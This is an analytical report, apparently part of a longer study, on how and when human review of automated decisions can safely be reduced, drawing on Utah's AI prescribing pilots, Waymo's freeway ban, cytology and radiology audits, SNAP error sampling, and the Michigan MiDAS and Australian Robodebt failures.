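Besides their powers under Doctronic's contract, officials can remove any company immediately if it breaks the law or its agreement, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*. Officials also meet each company monthly and consider whether its agreement needs adjusting, according to the office's account of the process. But the same page describes "cure periods" of, for example, 30 days in which companies can correct a breach without immediate penalties. If an agreement allowed 30 days for a safety failure, the invented service could issue another 1,000 renewals before it had to act.

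In the pilots with numerical pass marks, the marks determine only when a program can advance to the next phase. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that missing a benchmark "stops the advance", but doesn't say that it returns a program to an earlier phase. TechRepublic reports that Legion moves to sampling and "incident-driven audits" after meeting its two pass marks. Neither that report nor the state's summary gives an agreement rate below which physicians would resume checking everything. If agreement fell to 90% in the sampling phase, officials would have to decide what to do.

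When the medical board asked for Doctronic's suspension in April 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that physicians were still reviewing every refill. That was a good reason not to suspend the pilot, but it will no longer apply once the pilot reaches a later stage and physicians stop reviewing every refill.

Nolla's and Expect Fitness's automatic rule is a safeguard, particularly against sudden, obvious failures. It may be slow to respond to less obvious faults, because most wrong approvals don't lead to a severe adverse event that the company hears about. Suppose the invented service's update has raised serious errors to ten a month. If one in ten puts a patient in hospital and the company learns of one in five of those admissions, the rule would take five months on average to restore full review. Dodge's plan with a 10% sample would take one month on average, because the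 error itself triggers full review.

In the sampling phase, pilots of this kind must also review every reported adverse event and every clinical disagreement. These reviews could uncover a fault earlier, provided that someone uses the findings to decide whether to restore full review.

### Waymo's return to city streets

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, provides a recent example of a partial retreat. On 5 November 2026, three of its driverless cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from operating or testing driverless cars on freeways. Waymo continued to carry passengers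 on ordinary streets.

The department acted before anyone was hurt. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but the department called the cars "an imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. A rule like Nolla's, which requires a severe event, might not have applied.

Waymo's average record would not have justified California's freeway ban. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found in federal data that the company's crashes per million miles were falling. A good average can conceal a fault in one kind of situation, or with one drug among 192. By restricting only the affected roads, the department let the rest of the service continue. Utah could do the same with prescriptions, now that it approves each group of medicines separately. Physicians could go back to reviewing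 blood thinners while the program continued to renew allergy tablets.

The case also shows how a restriction can end too early. Waymo paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. It then changed its software and returned to freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that, according to the department, the November incidents occurred despite an earlier restriction and after those corrections. Waymo must now show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The department has not announced a required number of test miles or a maximum failure rate, so it will again have to judge when to let the cars return.

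Officials could see what had gone wrong much more easily than they could with a prescribing error. The incidents took place on public roads, and video of the second circulated widely before the ban became public. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) also reports that rules adopted in April had empowered the department to impose such targeted restrictions. A regulator with the same power over prescribing might have no evidence to act on for months.

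### Automatic triggers and officials' judgement

Automatic triggers set in advance are useful because they restore full review without a new debate among people who have reasons to hesitate. A company loses money when review returns. Officials who approved a pilot may be reluctant to conclude from one or two errors that it has gone wrong, and when errors are rare, they will seldom have more evidence than that.

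Restoring full review after one serious error can also discourage people from finding errors. Reviewers who work for the company, as Doctronic's do, then have a reason to classify a doubtful case as minor. An independent evaluator should therefore grade the errors that could trigger full review, and pharmacists' refusals to fill a renewal should count toward that trigger as well.

Review can be restored only if there are people to do it. The invented service would need about 29 extra hours a month, which its doctors could probably manage. A much larger service that has let its reviewing doctors go will have to stop issuing renewals until it can replace them, and patients may run out of medicine. A workable agreement would limit the number of automated decisions to what the available doctors could resume reviewing at short notice. The cost of keeping that capacity reduces the savings from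 withdrawing review, but without it an operator would be little better able to restore review than the benefit agencies in Michigan and Australia, which removed it all at once.

Officials should also be free to restore review before any set condition is met, because nobody can list every danger beforehand. A list of triggers for robotaxis might well have left out an attempt to drive around a police roadblock. It also makes sense to follow the ISO standard, in which set conditions always increase inspection and an authority decides whether to reduce it.

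For rare errors, the most useful trigger for full review would be a change in the program, the drug list or the patients. Full review of the affected cases could then resume on the day of the change, instead of months later when an error happened to be sampled. At the invented service, checking the first 250 renewals after an update would take about a week. If the update introduced a serious fault in one decision in 100, doctors who recognised every error would have a 92% chance of finding it. If the fault affected one in 1,000, the chance would be 22%.

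## Sample audits compared with full review in laboratories, radiology and benefits

The figures for the invented renewal service are based on assumed error rates and assumed reviewers. Laboratories and radiology departments have checked real work both by sampling it and by reviewing all of it, so the findings of the two methods can be compared. The closest parallel is the American rule that laboratories must re-examine at least 10% of the cervical smears they read as negative.

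### The 10% rule for cervical smears

A cytotechnologist searches each smear for abnormal cells and passes anything suspicious to a pathologist. If the cytotechnologist finds nothing, the patient gets a negative result and may not have another test for years. A missed abnormality is therefore equivalent to a wrong approval.

The federal rule, 42 CFR 493.1274, requires a supervisor or an experienced cytotechnologist to re-examine slides from at least 10% of negative cases. The laboratory can't report those cases until the second reader has finished, so the check protects the patients it covers, much like Medicare's 5% check before payment. New York's Clinical Laboratory Evaluation Program (2016) proposed a similar standard, under which laboratories choose cases at random but include patients at higher risk of cervical cancer.

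British laboratories chose a different check, called rapid review, in which a second reader spends about a minute on every slide that the first reader called negative or inadequate. When the Welsh screening programme began in 1999, all its laboratories and 96% of those in England used it, according to *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh programme.

In *Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing* (2000), Arbyn and Schenck pooled 14 studies of rapid review. Seven of their sources also had results from fully re-examining a random sample. The table converts their percentages into missed abnormalities found per 100,000 slides first read as negative.

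| | Rapid review of every slide | Full re-examination of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Any abnormality | 180 | 38 |
| Changes that can lead to cancer | 70 | 12 or 13 |
| High-grade changes, the most dangerous kind | 20 | 2 or 3 |

A one-minute rapid review is more likely to miss an abnormality on a slide than a full re-examination is. The 10% sample found 38 abnormal slides, so a full re-examination of every slide would have found about 380. Rapid review found a little under half of these. It found about 79% of high-grade changes, probably because severe changes are easier to see. These percentages are approximate because the two methods' results did not all come from the same laboratories.

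Rapid review still found far more because it covered every slide, whereas the sample left out nine in ten.

Rapid review of every slide takes more time than fully re-examining 10% of them, but that explains only part of its advantage. American rules limit a cytotechnologist to 100 slides in an eight-hour day, which allows nearly five minutes each. At that pace, fully re-examining 10% of 100,000 slides takes about 800 hours. Rapid review of all 100,000 takes about 1,900 hours at a minute each. That includes a full second look at the 3% or so that reviewers flag, most of which are false alarms. In the same 1,900 hours, a laboratory could fully re-examine 24% of the slides, but it would find half as many abnormalities as rapid review and less than a third as many high-grade ones.

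A prescribing service could try something similar by having doctors spend 20 seconds on each renewal. For 1,000 renewals a month, this would take five and a half hours, compared with about three for the 10% audit. Nobody has shown that doctors can recognise a dangerous renewal in 20 seconds, but if they caught even 40% of serious errors, they would almost certainly find at least one of the year's 12. The audit has a 58% chance of doing so.

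A 10% sample also provides little evidence about individual readers. If a cytotechnologist passes 10,000 slides a year, the second reader re-examines 1,000 of them and finds about four missed abnormalities. The second reader would find a missed high-grade change about once every four years.

*Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* describes how a Montreal hospital laboratory measured its readers' sensitivity between November 2006 and February 2008. Staff looked at each of the 51,792 routine smears for 45 to 90 seconds before the ordinary reading, so they had no earlier verdict to influence them. Across studies, this kind of prescreening has picked out about 65% of all abnormal slides and 86% of those with high-grade changes. The Montreal laboratory left out smears from high-risk patients because a pathologist already reviewed all of them, including those the first reader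 had called negative.

These findings date from when people screened every smear by eye. Wales now tests first for human papillomavirus, the cause of most cervical cancer, and examines the cells only if the virus is present. Abnormal slides are therefore much more common among those people now read, so a sample of the same size would find more of the misses.

### Peer review of radiologists' reports

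Radiologists also check samples of each other's work. In RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's peer review scheme, a radiologist who consults a patient's earlier scan while reading a new one grades the colleague's earlier report. Most of the published figures are based on a scale where 1 means agreement and 2 to 4 indicate increasingly obvious mistakes.

*A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* reports on a pilot version of the scheme, built into radiologists' computers. Reviewers disagreed with 0.7% of reports, compared with 2.9% to 4.4% in earlier studies. Nearly all the difference was in the mildest category of mistake, a score of 2. Reviewers gave that score to 0.1% of reports in the pilot and 1.4% to 3.6% elsewhere. The pilot included no CT or MRI scans, which tend to produce more of these scores.

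The reviewers may also account for part of the difference. The same paper cites a report that the rate of such scores for individual radiologists ranged from 0% to 7.3% within one institution. If reviewers differ that much in what they choose to record, a department can lower its discrepancy rate without improving its reports. Reviewers have a reason to be lenient with colleagues they expect to work with for years, and they also know what the first report concluded.

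*Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) gives a day-to-day error rate of about 3% to 5%, close to the usual RADPEER results, but notes that many studies designed to look for errors find much higher rates. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews one such result from Denmark. Ordinary reports there had recognised only 72% of the chest X-rays that a fresh expert reading found abnormal. The misses amounted to about a fifth of all the X-rays in the study, several times the usual RADPEER rate. Many were probably minor findings that the first radiologist saw no reason to mention, so the gap exaggerates the number of harmful mistakes.

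Senior doctors also find more discrepancies when they check every report by a trainee:

- In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, consultants disagreed with 144 of 993 reports on urgent CT and MRI scans (14.5%). In 56 cases (5.6%), the disagreement could have changed the patient's treatment.
- In *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies*, which used the RADPEER scale, consultants disagreed with 14% of trainees' reports on 1,250 CT scans, and 6% had major discrepancies.

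Trainees make more mistakes than experienced radiologists, and these scans are harder to read than most X-rays, so the figures suggest but don't prove that RADPEER undercounts errors. Proving it would require independent readers to recheck reports that RADPEER reviewers had passed.

Of the 993 trainee reports, 18 contained a major discrepancy. A random 5% sample would have covered about 50 reports and had roughly a 40% chance of including none of the 18, however good the second reader was. The consultants read every report, so they could correct all the mistakes they recognised.

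### Normal chest X-rays reported by software

Some hospitals want software to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, which would remove much of the routine reading. The Lithuanian company Oxipit makes ChestLink, the first program to receive European certification for this use. Oxipit's *AI autonomy in medical imaging* describes three stages:

1. The hospital runs the program on past X-rays, often from about two years, and compares its results with the original reports. This takes between three weeks and three months and shows how many X-rays the program could report alone, which ranges from a few percent to 60%.
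2. The program runs in the background while radiologists report as usual. Staff from the company and the hospital examine the mismatches.
3. Where regulators allow it, the program reports the X-rays it rates as almost certainly normal, and the company and hospital continue to hold audit meetings.

ChestLink ran under supervision for more than a year, on over 500,000 X-rays, before its certification in 2022, according to MedImaging's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application reads chest X-rays without radiologist involvement*. Oxipit's outline gives no maximum error rate for moving from one stage to the next.

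A program's error rate depends on the measure chosen, as a test on past X-rays from Finnish primary care shows. Oxipit's *ChestLink autonomous AI application clinical performance* reports that the program recognised 99.8% of abnormal X-rays among 9,579 cases, missed no critical findings and cleared 36.4% of the normal X-rays. These figures imply that it cleared about 1,700 X-rays, of which roughly ten were abnormal. It therefore missed 0.2% of abnormal X-rays, but about 0.6% of its "normal" reports were wrong.

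Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands has tested ChestLink on about 20,000 X-rays, past and current. According to Oxipit's *Transforming radiology workflows*, the program could have reported 15% to 20% of them alone, with 99.9% sensitivity. The hospital has not moved to unsupervised reporting because the law still requires a doctor to validate results. It is also studying a slightly lower sensitivity, which would let the program clear many more X-rays but miss more abnormalities.

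Some clinics in Singapore already act on the software's reading of a chest X-ray before a radiologist has reported on it. CHI's *Reducing Time to Clinical Decision (TCD) after Chest X-Ray in NHGP* (2025) found that this cut the average time to a decision by 12 minutes, or 36%. The radiologist's formal report can still find something the software missed, but only after the patient has seen the doctor.

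In the largest prospective test, Vasilev, Sychev and colleagues ran three companies' programs on 575,549 routine chest examinations in Moscow between May and September 2024 (*Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations*, 2025). The programs classified 54.8% of the examinations as normal, and the researchers report clinically significant errors in 0.05% of cases. This was a silent trial, in which radiologists still reported every examination and the software's output did not affect care.

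The 0.05% error rate is a share of all examinations, including those the programs flagged for a radiologist. Bazhin, Vasilev and Vladzymyrskyy (2025), in *Errors in automated triage of preventive chest scans*, analysed 411 abnormal X-rays that the programs had classified as normal and judged 290 of these errors clinically significant. The programs had classified 315,491 X-rays as normal, so the rate of clinically significant errors among them was 0.09%, or about one in 1,090. This is close to the invented service's rate of one serious error in 1,000 decisions.

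In two other large studies in the review by Vasilev and colleagues, the error rate among cleared X-rays was similar, but the share of abnormal X-rays that the software missed was very different:

| Study | X-rays called normal | Abnormal ones among them | Errors among cleared X-rays | Share of all abnormal X-rays missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow screening | 315,491 | 290 | 1 in 1,090 | 0.1% |
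| Visa applicants, United Arab Emirates | 936,252 | 749 | 1 in 1,250 | 4% |
| Indian health system | 1,010,825 | 1,011 | 1 in 1,000 | 33% |

The Indian software missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, but abnormal X-rays were so rare that only one in 1,000 of the X-rays it cleared was abnormal. An audit of 300 cleared X-rays would probably find no errors in any of these three settings. To detect the difference, the operator has to estimate the number of misses from a much larger sample and compare it with the number of abnormal X-rays the software caught. The Moscow percentage also overstates the software's performance, because it counts all 260,058 flagged X-rays as truly abnormal.

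Errors are much easier to find where more patients are ill. In a prospective study at a Singapore hospital, also in the review, software classified 5,989 X-rays as normal, but 299 of them, or one in twenty, were abnormal. An auditor who reread 100 of the 5,989 would almost certainly find a mistake. An audit large enough for a hospital may therefore be far too small for a screening programme that uses similar software, where fewer patients are ill.

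The review, co-written by members of the Moscow team, concludes that such software is ready for clinical use but rates the certainty of the evidence as low. Only two of the 11 studies were prospective, and five had a high risk of bias.

### Second readers that repeat the same mistakes

To test whether a second program would catch the first one's errors, the Moscow researchers ran the 411 missed X-rays through another company's program (Bazhin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026, *The feasibility of double automated reading of chest radiographic screening results*). The second program classified 130 of them as abnormal (31.6%), including 74 of the 290 significant misses (25.5%).

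The result depended heavily on which program did the checking. One caught about 36% of the 358 X-rays that the other two had missed. Another checked 53 X-rays that a different company's program had missed, and it missed all of them too.

Patients' records and earlier scans might have helped more than another program. Bazhin and colleagues report that when two experienced radiologists reviewed the 290 significant misses with this information, they found something useful in it in 198 cases (68%). Of the 188 patients whose X-rays showed signs such as those of pneumonia, 161 had symptoms of a respiratory infection and abnormal breathing sounds on record. The researchers suggest sending such patients straight to a radiologist.

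Once radiologists stop reading the X-rays that software has called normal, a hospital also loses the comparison that revealed these misses, as Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. Writing about Britain, where the law still prohibits unsupervised reporting, they suggest that radiologists read a random sample of these X-rays, because reports of harm are unlikely to reveal enough of the errors.

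Such a check would find few errors at a single hospital. Leiden takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year, of which ChestLink might clear 4,000. If its error rate were the same as in Moscow, it would make about four significant misses a year. Radiologists rereading 10% of the cleared X-rays would find one every two and a half to three years, even if they recognised every miss. A 10% check in Moscow would have covered about 31,500 X-rays and found around 29 significant misses in five months, but left about 260 others undetected.

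### Food assistance, where a sample works

America's food assistance programme, SNAP, uses sampling to estimate how often states pay the wrong amount, which is a more suitable purpose. State reviewers check whether randomly selected households received the right benefit. They interview each household and verify details such as income, so they can find mistakes that the original file doesn't show. Federal reviewers then recheck some of the cases.

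The national error rate was 10.62% in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the department that runs the programme (USDA, 2026), down from 10.93% the year before (USDA, 2025). The rate measures money rather than households and adds overpayments and underpayments together. They totalled $10.1 billion, according to FOX 4's *USDA* (2026).

Errors in SNAP payments are common enough to measure easily. If one in ten of a state's payments were wrong, a of review of 1,000 households would find about 100 errors, and the estimated share of wrong payments would usually be within two percentage points of the true figure. The official calculation is more complicated because it weights errors by their size, but reviewers still have plenty of errors to learn from. In Moscow, by contrast, rereading 1,000 cleared X-rays would have turned up about one significant miss.

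Even so, a sample of this size is less reliable for deciding whether a state's error rate is above or below a threshold. States with rates above 6% have to submit a plan to correct their errors. From the 2028 fiscal year they must also pay at least 5% of the cost of benefits, according to Grocery Dive, and can choose whether their 2025 or 2026 rate counts. If 6.5% of a state's payments were wrong, a sample of 1,000 households would still have about a one in four chance of giving a figure below 6%. A state with a true rate of 5.5% would run a similar risk of getting a figure above 6%. APHSA (2026), which represents state agencies, warns that the rates are sensitive and can fluctuate significantly. Letting states choose the better of two years also makes it easier to pass by luck, as repeated attempts at a phase gate do.

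Financial penalties give states a reason to find fewer errors, and this has already distorted the figures once. The department published no national rate for 2015 or 2016 because it could not rely on the states' data. In 2017, Virginia and Wisconsin each paid about $7 million to settle federal allegations that they had biased their reviews to lower their reported error rates. Federal staff had rechecked some cases, but this did not keep the data reliable. The physicians who review renewals for Doctronic have a similar incentive.

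A sample audit directly helps few households. A state that checks 1,000 of the 500,000 households on the programme reaches one in 500. An underpaid family outside the sample keeps receiving too little until a caseworker reviews its benefit or the family notices and complains. The state can use the errors it finds to improve its forms or retrain its staff, which may prevent future mistakes, but the estimated error rate doesn't identify the other families it has already underpaid.

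## Two benefit systems that removed human review without stages

Michigan's unemployment agency and Australia's welfare department each let software decide that people owed them money, often with no officer checking the decision first. Both programs could spread someone's earnings over weeks when they had earned nothing, and both kept running long after the first warnings. In these systems, a demand for money that the person did not owe is equivalent to a wrong approval.

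### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Until 2013, Michigan's computer system let staff use their judgement before the agency accused a claimant of fraud. The specification for its replacement, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), called for software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. The agency's consultant, CSG, had suggested that the software only recommend decisions and that an examiner review each one. Even that review might have been weak, because examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the software. By the time MiDAS started in October 2013, the agency had laid off about 400 people, a third of its workforce, according to Bridge Magazine.

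The same court's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* explains how the software reached a finding. When an employer's wage records didn't match a claimant's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. It recorded fraud if the claimant didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post. It also recorded fraud if the claimant ticked certain answers, even if they said they had not meant to give false information. MiDAS had no way to judge intent, which fraud depends on.

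The software then sent a demand for repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. If claimants didn't pay, the state could seize their tax refunds and part of their wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the case, received a demand for $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380. She had not answered a questionnaire that the agency posted to her online account about ten months after her benefits ended.

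Many false findings came from a shortcut called income spreading. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but eligibility for benefits depends on weekly earnings, so the software divided the quarter's wages by 13. Kevin Grifka, an electrician, earned $9,407.13 before his employer laid him off in February 2014, then nothing for the rest of the quarter, according to a lawsuit described by Bridge Magazine. The software spread his wages over all 13 weeks, at about $724 a week, so he seemed to have been working while he claimed benefits. The agency demanded nearly $13,000 and later returned everything it had taken.

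MiDAS also lacked some of the evidence because it couldn't read some records from the old computer or some forms that claimants had faxed, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprinted Detroit Free Press investigation. That investigation, the court records, Bridge Magazine and Michigan Public (2015) together show when the warnings came.

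| Date | Who gave the warning | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | An appeal judge | A "glitch" in MiDAS had produced a false fraud finding |
| May 2014 | CSG, the agency's consultant | Documents behind older cases were often no longer available |
| During 2014 | Agency staff, speaking to a law professor | The computer's decisions were faulty, and managers weren't listening |
| July 2015 | The press | Lawyers were seeing a surge of "robo-fraud" cases |
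| August 2015 | Agency staff, speaking to the director | The system was finding fraud too often |

The director then had the automatic findings switched off, and trained staff went back to reviewing every potential fraud case. The agency had gone 22 months without human review, including 15 months after the judge's ruling. In September, the US Labor Department told the agency that an automated system was not allowed to make fraud findings. The agency replied that it could find no such limit in the regulations.

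Fraud cases rose from 7,164 in 2013 to 23,385 in 2014, according to Bridge Magazine. The increase could mean either that the software was wrong or that it was catching fraud that staff had missed. CSG had advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud, so managers had reason to expect more cases.

Appeals gave much clearer evidence of errors. Judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings they reviewed, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). But only about 7% of cases went to appeal. The state later counted 4,955 fraud cases from this period that had gone through appeals and 62,784 that had not. Some claimants had moved house or stopped checking their online accounts, and learned of the accusation only when money was missing from their wages or tax refund.

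### How many of Michigan's findings were wrong

The best-known figure for MiDAS is an error rate of 93%. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud and that 93% of the findings the state had re-examined so far were wrong. That percentage comes from a review of 22,427 cases, which found no fraud in 20,965 (Michigan Building Trades, 2017).

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers the 62,784 cases without an appeal. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of them, and reviewers reversed 85% of those findings, or about 34,000, a lower rate than in the first batch. If the 40,195 include the first 22,427 cases, reviewers reversed only about 74% of the rest. Either the first batch was not typical, or reviewers became stricter about what counted as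 an error.

A claimant could still owe money after a reversal. The agency says that in most of these cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. They might still have had to repay the benefits, but they did not owe the penalty, which was often four times as large.

In the other 22,589 cases, the computer raised the issue and referred it to an investigator. Reviewers reversed 44% of those findings. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap between 85% and 44% doesn't measure how much the investigators helped. But the 44% error rate shows that involving a person was not enough to prevent frequent errors. The court found that staff could make fraud findings using the same decision rules as the software. An examiner who followed those rules would treat an unanswered questionnaire as fraud, as MiDAS did.

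Correcting the errors took far longer than making them. The state settled a federal lawsuit in February 2017, agreeing to review the findings and end income spreading, and Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. A separate class action did not end until 29 January 2024, when a state court gave final approval to a settlement, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the settlement provided $20 million for about 3,000 people.

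In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled in favor of two agency supervisors. It reasoned that the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and could have appealed before the state took any money, and that no earlier case clearly made this procedure unlawful. The ruling concerned the supervisors' liability and did not address whether the software's findings were accurate.

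### Australia's averaged debts

Australia's welfare department had long compared the earnings reported by people on benefits with their tax records. Officers used to look into any mismatch. The department began piloting the scheme later known as Robodebt in early 2015 and moved the process online in September 2016. Services Australia, the agency that now pays these benefits, lists four versions of the scheme under different names up to late 2019.

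Under Robodebt, people had to explain the mismatch themselves, sometimes by finding payslips several years old. If they did not, the system could use their average income for the year instead. BTW Media points out that averaging was older than the scheme. Robodebt changed the scale on which the department used it and who had to produce the evidence.

Suppose someone is out of work from July to December, receives benefits, and correctly reports no earnings. From January to June, they earn A$1,000 a week and claim nothing. Their income for the Australian tax year, which runs from July to June, is A$26,000, an average of A$500 a week. Averaging makes it look as if they failed to report A$500 a week while on benefits, so the system calculates a debt they don't owe, even though the tax record and the division are both correct.

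Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote a report for the later inquiry, explains in Austaxpolicy that averaging assumes stable earnings all year. That assumption is unlikely to be true for people with irregular hours, particularly students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year. They are also more likely than steady full-time workers to need benefits for part of a year, so the method was least reliable for the people it was used on.

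The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that averaging as the scheme used it was neither accurate nor lawful. In the preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner calls averaging "patently unreliable" as a way to determine benefits without other evidence.

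The first warning came from inside the government before the scheme began. LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, reports that the department responsible for welfare policy raised the need to change the law in January and February 2015. The proposal that later went to Cabinet did not disclose the plan to use averaging. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the scheme continued after its launch despite inquiries by several oversight bodies and repeated tribunal rulings against averaged debts. Those rulings settled only the cases before the tribunal, so the department could go on averaging other people's incomes.

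The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court. That was more than three years after the online launch and almost five after the first internal warning. Later versions of the scheme had already brought more staff back into the process but still used averaging.

In May 2020 the government announced refunds of about A$721 million. Later that year it agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million to settle a further class action. Refunds could not undo all the harm. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

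### What a small review phase would have found

If Michigan's first 50 automated findings were as unreliable as the rest, about 42 were wrong. Had examiners checked all 50 before the state issued them, they would have found eight or nine of the errors even if they recognised only one in five. The chance of their finding none would have been about 1 in 11,000. At an hour per case, the check would have taken one examiner little more than a week.

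A sample audit would have worked almost as quickly. The software alone decided an average of about 420 of these cases a week, so a 5% sample would have contained 21, about 18 of them wrong. For faults this common, the third premise of the argument for withdrawal holds, because the audit finds them in the first week. Review before issue would also have protected the people whom the software accused that week.

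Both calculations assume that reviewers ask the right question. An Australian officer who checked only whether the software had divided each person's annual income correctly would have agreed with every debt, although none of the averaged debts had a proper legal basis. To find the error, the officer would have needed payslips showing when each person earned the money. People who apply a bad rule make the same bad decisions as a program that applies it, which may be why neither Australia's pilot nor its later use of more staff ended the scheme.

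A lawyer could have found the legal fault by reading the law, without sampling any decisions. Officials had already pointed out the problem before the department raised its first debt. A phase gate for a new kind of decision should therefore require a written legal opinion as well as a count of errors.

A gate would also have put the burden of proof on the operator, since human review would have stayed in place until the operator showed that the decisions were right. In both places the software kept running by default, so claimants, judges and staff had to show that it was wrong, one case at a time, to managers who could ignore them. With a gate, Michigan's managers could have disregarded the bad results only by openly breaking their own rule. They might still have done so, because an agency that wants more fraud findings and has already laid off a third of its staff has strong reasons to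 approve its own system.

Neither case helps much with the rare errors that matter most in prescribing. If the hypothetical renewal service reviewed 50 decisions, it would have a 5% chance of finding one of its serious errors, which occur once in 1,000. A patient whose renewal is wrongly approved also gets no clear sign of the error. MiDAS's victims did get one when the state began taking their wages, and their complaints still took many months to have any effect.

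## Results from Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah kept doctors in charge when its first prescribing program went live in January 2026, avoiding the mistake made in Michigan and Australia. By early December 2026, only one of the five clinical pilots, Doctronic's, appeared to have public results. Doctors usually agreed with the program, but pairs of doctors opposed 13 of its renewals on safety grounds. Nobody had reported a serious injury. Nearly all the figures come from the company and date from the phase when a doctor checked every renewal before it reached the pharmacy.

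### The first five months

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it had received two monthly reports from Doctronic. Neither the company nor the public had told it of a serious safety incident. The office said it needed more time before drawing firm conclusions.

In May the state released percentages for the first five months. According to TechTarget, the program recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and 69% of the escalations, and considered the remaining 31% of escalations overly cautious.

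Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement, six points above the first physician's approval rate of 91%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains the difference. When the first physician did not approve a renewal and asked for more information, a second physician reviewed the case, and the 97% includes every renewal that either physician found appropriate. The second physician therefore approved about two-thirds of the disputed renewals, leaving 3% of all recommended renewals that neither physician approved.

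For every 1,000 cases, the percentages work out roughly as follows:

| Program's decision | Physicians' verdict | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First physician wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| Renew | Neither approved | 22 |
| Escalate | Physician agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Physician thought it overly cautious | 87 |

Seeking a second opinion only when the first physician objects can raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If second physicians had also read the 655 renewals that the first physicians approved, and had objected to 5% of them, both physicians would have approved only 622 of the 720 recommended renewals, or 86%.

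The choice between the 97% and 91% agreement figures could decide whether a program advances. Nolla Health's program needs at least 95% agreement to leave its first stage, so it would pass with 97% and fail with 91%. Legion Health's program needs more than 98%, so it would fail with either figure. Doctronic's contract sets no pass mark and doesn't specify whether a second physician's approval cancels the first physician's objection.

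Both figures also leave out some of the risk to patients. The physicians who asked for more information wanted items such as laboratory results. The second reviewers then judged each renewal using the information the program had gathered, which may not have included those results. A second reviewer could therefore reasonably approve a renewal that a blood test would have shown to be dangerous.

Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of cases behind the percentages, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The 95% confidence interval for the 91% figure would be 84% to 96% if it came from 100 renewals, and 87% to 94% if it came from 300.

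The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a later set of slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agree with the program as often as they agree with each other, but gives no figures. The second readings behind the 97% can't support this more favourable comparison, because they covered only disputed cases, and the two physicians disagreed in most of those. A fair test would need blind double readings of a random sample.

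### Records from the first nine months

The Utah Investigative Journalism Project later obtained data that Doctronic had reported to the state. The public radio station KUER published the data on 22 October 2026 in *Utah's AI prescription pilot mindset is more tech bro than doctor, critics say*. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of the article, patients made 2,317 refill requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Two physicians both disagreed with the AI about safety in 13 of the renewals they reviewed.

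Fewer than 600 out of 2,317 requests is less than 26%, far below the 72% of cases in which the program had recommended renewal by May. The two figures may count different things. If the 72% covered only requests that reached a decision, and physicians approved most of the recommended renewals, then at most about 900 did. The other 1,400 or more would have stopped earlier, perhaps because the drug was not on the list, the identity check failed or the patient gave up. Or the program may have become more cautious after May. The difference matters for safety as well as convenience, because the patients who drop out may have more complicated cases than those who finish.

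The records are the first to give a count of safety objections, but the number of renewals reviewed is still missing. The range is wide:

| If the 13 objections came from | Observed rate | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 600 renewals | 2.2% (1 in 46) | 3.4% |
| 2,317 renewals | 0.6% (1 in 178) | 0.9% |

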